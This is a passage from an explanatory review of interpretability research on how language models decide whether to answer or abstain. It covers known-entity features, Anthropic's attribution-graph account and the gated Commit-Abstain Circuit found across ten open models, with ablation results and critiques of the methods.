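The researchers also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and altering the features shifted this response only slightly. A signal can therefore strongly affect whether a model abstains but have little effect on what it reports about its own knowledge.

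Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using only questions the chat models had answered. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of an unexplained fire. This suggests that the feature signals missing information more broadly than name recognition does, but predicting errors doesn't show that the model uses it to decide whether to answer.

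### Abstention as a default

According to the summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, and that recognizing a name activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses this default. If the feature activates when it shouldn't, the model invents an answer.

Here is how a correct answer would come about, using one of the names from the Gemma experiments.

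1. A user asks when LeBron James was born, and the default "can't answer" state is active.
2. The familiar name activates the known-entity feature.
3. That feature suppresses the default, so the model no longer leans towards abstaining.
4. Other parts of the network retrieve the date, and the model gives it.

If the question is about Wilson Brown, the second step doesn't happen. The default stays active and the model says it doesn't know.

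The mistake occurs when the model recognises a name but has not learned the requested fact. For example, a user might ask for the title of a paper by a researcher whose name is common in the training data but whose publications the model never learned.

1. The default "can't answer" state is active, as before.
2. The familiar name activates the known-entity feature.
3. The feature suppresses the default, although it carries no information about the researcher's papers.
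4. The network has no title to retrieve, so the model produces one that sounds plausible.

Ferrando and colleagues created much the same failure artificially when they strengthened the known-entity feature for Wilson Brown.

Anthropic's researchers built this account from attribution graphs, which are diagrams that estimate how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. They tested the connections by suppressing or injecting features. According to the same summary, the graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the mechanism may not explain every abstention.

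The Gemma 2 results fit this account only partly. If abstention were Gemma's default and recognition switched it off, strengthening the known-entity feature should have reduced abstention sharply. Abstention fell only slightly, while removing the unknown-entity direction had a large effect. Gemma 2 2B seems to rely more on a positive signal that a name is unfamiliar. The difference could be real or come from the methods, because the two studies used different models and different ways of decomposing activations.

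### How gating identifies the Commit-Abstain Circuit

Name features concern one kind of missing knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues instead looked for all the components that produce the margin they had measured in ten open models. The margin is positive when the best token for starting an answer scores higher than the best token for starting an abstention.

The components were attention heads and MLP sublayers (an MLP sublayer processes each position in the text separately). Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could estimate how much it raises or lowers the margin. To identify the important components, they multiplied each candidate's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained only the gates, not the model's weights.

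1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from the result, they added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed mostly closed anyway, they called its component abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the result of the first step, they added pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed mostly open anyway, they called its component commitment-promoting.

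Components whose gates simply followed the pressure were irrelevant. The researchers kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight of ten runs. These components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components (median 5.2%).

The researchers narrowed the candidates to about 80 per model, which limited how large a circuit could be. But when they quadrupled the candidates in three models, the circuits gained at most two components of either kind. The circuit's contributions alone gave a margin with the same sign as the full margin in 88.4% of cases, which is far better than chance because the full margin favoured answering about half the time.

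### Early commitment and late correction

Commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier in the network than abstention-promoting ones. By 70% of the way through the layers, there were on average 2.5 commitment-promoting components for every abstention-promoting one. By the last layer, the numbers were about equal.

The margin also tended to rise through most of the network, even on unanswerable questions that the model went on to decline. On those questions, the margin dropped sharply after 80% of the layers. When the model wrongly answered an unanswerable question, the margin kept rising until 90% of the layers and fell too late to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a commitment to answer early and then fail to correct it.

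Components that promote abstention came later in the network, on average, than those that promote committing to an answer, but the gap varied by model. It was 14% of the network's depth in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

The labels are also easy to misread because they depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering or abstaining. The first row of the next table is Nguyen and colleagues' example, and the second is an invented counterpart.

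| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −1.5 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the first row always pushes towards answering, but training closes its gate because it pushes hardest when the model should abstain. The component in the second row pushes towards abstention exactly when a question is unanswerable, and never pushes towards answering. Training keeps its gate open because this is useful, so the rule labels it commitment-promoting. The rule could therefore place a good detector of unanswerable questions on the commitment side of the circuit.

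### Removing and amplifying the components

The effects of removing components suggest that this happens. The next table shows the average effects across the ten models.

| Components removed | Switched from abstaining to answering | Switched from answering to abstaining | Change in the margin's AUROC for answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |

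Removing the models' commitment-promoting components made them answer more often and made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40. Removing the same number of other components, chosen at random, lowered the average AUROC by only 0.069. Many of the components labelled commitment-promoting must therefore help models detect when they should abstain, at least indirectly.

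The average effect of removing abstention-promoting components covers large differences between models. Removing them made Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini switch to answering on about half of all questions. In four of the other models, more decisions switched to abstaining than to answering, the opposite of the effect expected from the label "abstention-promoting".

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs by different amounts, and the labels fit the results better at first. They amplified commitment-promoting components on answerable questions that the model had declined, and abstention-promoting components on unanswerable questions that it had answered. The averages below are calculated from the ten models' results.

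| Amplification | Answerable questions declined, with commitment-promoting components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered, with abstention-promoting components amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 26.3% |

Amplifying either kind of component threefold reduced the targeted error by about a third but increased the opposite error. Amplifying commitment-promoting components raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 41.8%, and amplifying abstention-promoting ones raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplification changed the models' general willingness to answer, much as steering did for Gemma 3, but did not make them better at choosing when to answer.

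At higher settings, amplifying commitment-promoting components almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying abstention-promoting components lost most of its effect. The researchers take this as evidence that commitment is the stronger tendency and that abstention is too weak to override it alone.

A simpler explanation is that extreme interventions scramble the token scores. The margin compares the highest score among the 17 tokens that can start an abstention with the highest score among all other tokens in the vocabulary. If the scores of 100,000 tokens were scrambled, one of those 17 would have the highest score only about 0.02% of the time. The model would then count as answering nearly every time, whatever the researchers had amplified. This would produce the results in both columns at the highest settings, so the results for threefold amplification are better evidence about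 how the components normally work.

### Unanswerable questions and missing knowledge

The circuit's individual contributions contain useful information that is lost when the model adds them together. The researchers trained a small network on these contributions to decide whether each question was answerable, and it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A network trained on an equal number of components from outside the circuit was right 69.4% of the time.

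This information mostly concerns whether a question can be answered at all. One of the three test sets has open questions with no definitive answer, another has questions paired with passages that don't contain the answer, and the third has questions for which the researchers removed a document the model needed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so the study wouldn't cover the Rosenblatt question if a model had never learned the answer.

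If a model declines an answerable question because it doesn't know the answer, the scoring counts this as a false abstention, even though declining was sensible. Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the answerable questions in the multi-step reasoning set, and it might have got many of them wrong if it had answered.

Some of the questions labeled unanswerable are debatable too. One is whether data sharing and simple tools could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, as a doctor might have, but the study counts this as answering without support.

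Nguyen and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to reconcile with the informal analysis. The model declined 65% of the open questions without definitive answers in their study, but 24% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are broadly similar, in the informal analysis. Differences in the questions, the prompts or the labelling of replies could all have contributed.

The two studies also differ on how well activations reveal answerability. Nguyen and colleagues' trained network, applied to SelfAware without further training, was right 76.4% of the time for this model, compared with 97.4% for the probe in the informal analysis. The inputs and accuracy measures differ, but the probe was trained on SelfAware, so much of its success may come from features of that question set.

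### One variable, several or a competition?

Several signals seem to affect whether a model answers, but none identified so far fully explains the decision. Name familiarity has the best causal support, at least in Gemma 2 2B, but it doesn't indicate which facts about a familiar name the model knows. Whether a question is answerable can be read from the internal states of many models, yet they often answer unanswerable questions anyway. Probes for correctness mostly work only within one kind of task. In Gemma 4, the activations just after an answer predicted later abstention far better than they predicted correctness.

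Finding some components that favour answering and others that favour abstaining is weak evidence that a model has separate, competing tendencies to answer and to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues analyse the difference between two token scores, and any such difference is a sum of positive and negative contributions. The same method would find components for and against "Paris" when a model chooses between Paris and London.

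The two accounts of the competition also seem to conflict over which side comes first. In Anthropic's account, abstention is the default and recognition overrides it, whereas in the Commit-Abstain Circuit, commitment builds up first and abstention appears late. Both could be true, because a "can't answer" state might form in the middle of a network but affect the scores of words like "Unfortunately" only in the last layers. The order in which components affect the output therefore doesn't show which tendency the model starts with.

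The commitment-promoting components may instead act roughly like an estimate, and the abstention-promoting components like a threshold. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed many decisions but left the ranking of questions almost intact, as moving a threshold would. The match is loose because removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models much more willing to answer.

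A single estimate could still exist earlier in the network. Dozens of components might take it as input and pass it on, and Nguyen and colleagues' method would measure each one's contribution without showing that the contributions had a common source.
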